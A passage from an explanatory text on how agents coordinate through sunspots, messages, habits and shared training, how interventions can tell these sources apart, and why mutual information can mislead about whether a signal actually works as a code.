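The order can also be reversed. In two experiments, people apparently needed shared experience or language before they could use a sunspot. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, the symbols @ and # became useful mainly to fixed partners, who had a shared history. In Duffy and Fisher's market, random announcements affected prices only when subjects knew from training what the words meant.

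An earlier stage can even hinder a later one. Agents that have settled on C may never learn to use a coin that appears later, and agents that have learned to rely on a coin may mismatch when it disappears.

The earlier stages are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones, though they can help. The evidence that they help is stronger for the second step, because Skyrms found that temporary signals led more populations to a convention that could last without them. For the first step, agents have a clear motive to capture a signal that others follow, but the animal examples start from cues that were already informative. A sunspot can also be useful without leading to talk. Danassis and colleagues found that when fish were scarce, their fishing agents learned 13% faster on average with a varying signal, although the agents could still learn a sustainable strategy without it.

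### Telling the stages apart

Seeing two agents match is not enough to tell what they are relying on. Interfering with one possible source of coordination at a time gives better evidence. The table shows what should happen to coordination immediately after each change, before the agents relearn.

| Change | Sunspot | Messages | Turn-taking based on the last round | Settled habit | Shared training |
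|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each agent a separately drawn signal | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Swap messages between rounds | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Hide earlier rounds but keep learned responses | Same | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Replace one agent with a copy that has never played | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same |

Two Q-learners that always play C have a settled habit. The habit came from past play, but they no longer need the record of that play, so hiding the record changes nothing. A new partner with no experience exposes the habit, but coordination may continue as before if the partner comes from a population that already shares the convention.

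Swapping messages between rounds is usually a cleaner test than silencing the channel. An agent that has never encountered silence may fail because the situation is new, even if it had been ignoring the messages. Swapped messages are still familiar inputs, but they no longer match the sender's information or planned actions.

Ezaki and colleagues made the first change in the table when they compared copies of a language model that shared an identifying number with copies that had separate ones. They traced the copies' agreement to the shared number. The copies had no incentive to agree, but the test identifies the source of the correlation just as well without one.

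If coordination does not fall, the agents may have a backup. A pair that takes turns could keep track of whose turn it is by remembering the last round or by counting rounds, so an observer would have to remove both. If coordination falls and later recovers, the agents were using the source but did not need it.

### When correlation misleads

A code needs to meet two separate conditions. The message must depend on what the sender knows or intends, which researchers sometimes call positive signalling. Changing only the message must also change the listener's action, which they sometimes call positive listening.

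For a message m and an action a, mutual information is

I = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of message and action. It can also measure the link between a message and what the sender knows. In the example of the closed opera, agent 1's announcement always reveals whether the opera is open, but the mutual information is only 0.72 bits, because the answer is usually yes. Condorelli and Furlan avoid this problem by dividing by the entropy of the state, which is the total uncertainty that a message could remove. The result here would be 1.

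Correlation can mislead. Suppose both agents follow a fair coin, and agent 1 also announces the action it is about to take. Agent 2 ignores the announcement, but its action still matches the announcement every time because both depend on the coin. With the captured coin, by contrast, agent 1 always announces heads and agent 2 always responds with C.

| | Both follow a coin, and agent 1 also talks | Agent 1 controls the coin |
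|---|---|---|
| Message depends on what agent 1 knows or intends | Yes | No |
| Mutual information between message and agent 2's action | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Agent 2's action changes if someone switches the message | Never | Always |

The first case has perfect correlation, but the message has no effect. The second has no correlation because nothing varies, yet switching the announcement to tails would make agent 2 play D.

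The stag hunters on Zollman's grid present the same difficulty. At the end of a typical run, almost everyone hunts stag, so the signals have almost no mutual information with the actions. Most players would hunt stag whatever signal they received. But some, whom Zollman calls Nationalists, hunt stag only with players who send the same signal as they do. Their neighbors all send that signal, so they always hunt stag. Changing the signals a Nationalist receives would make it hunt hare.
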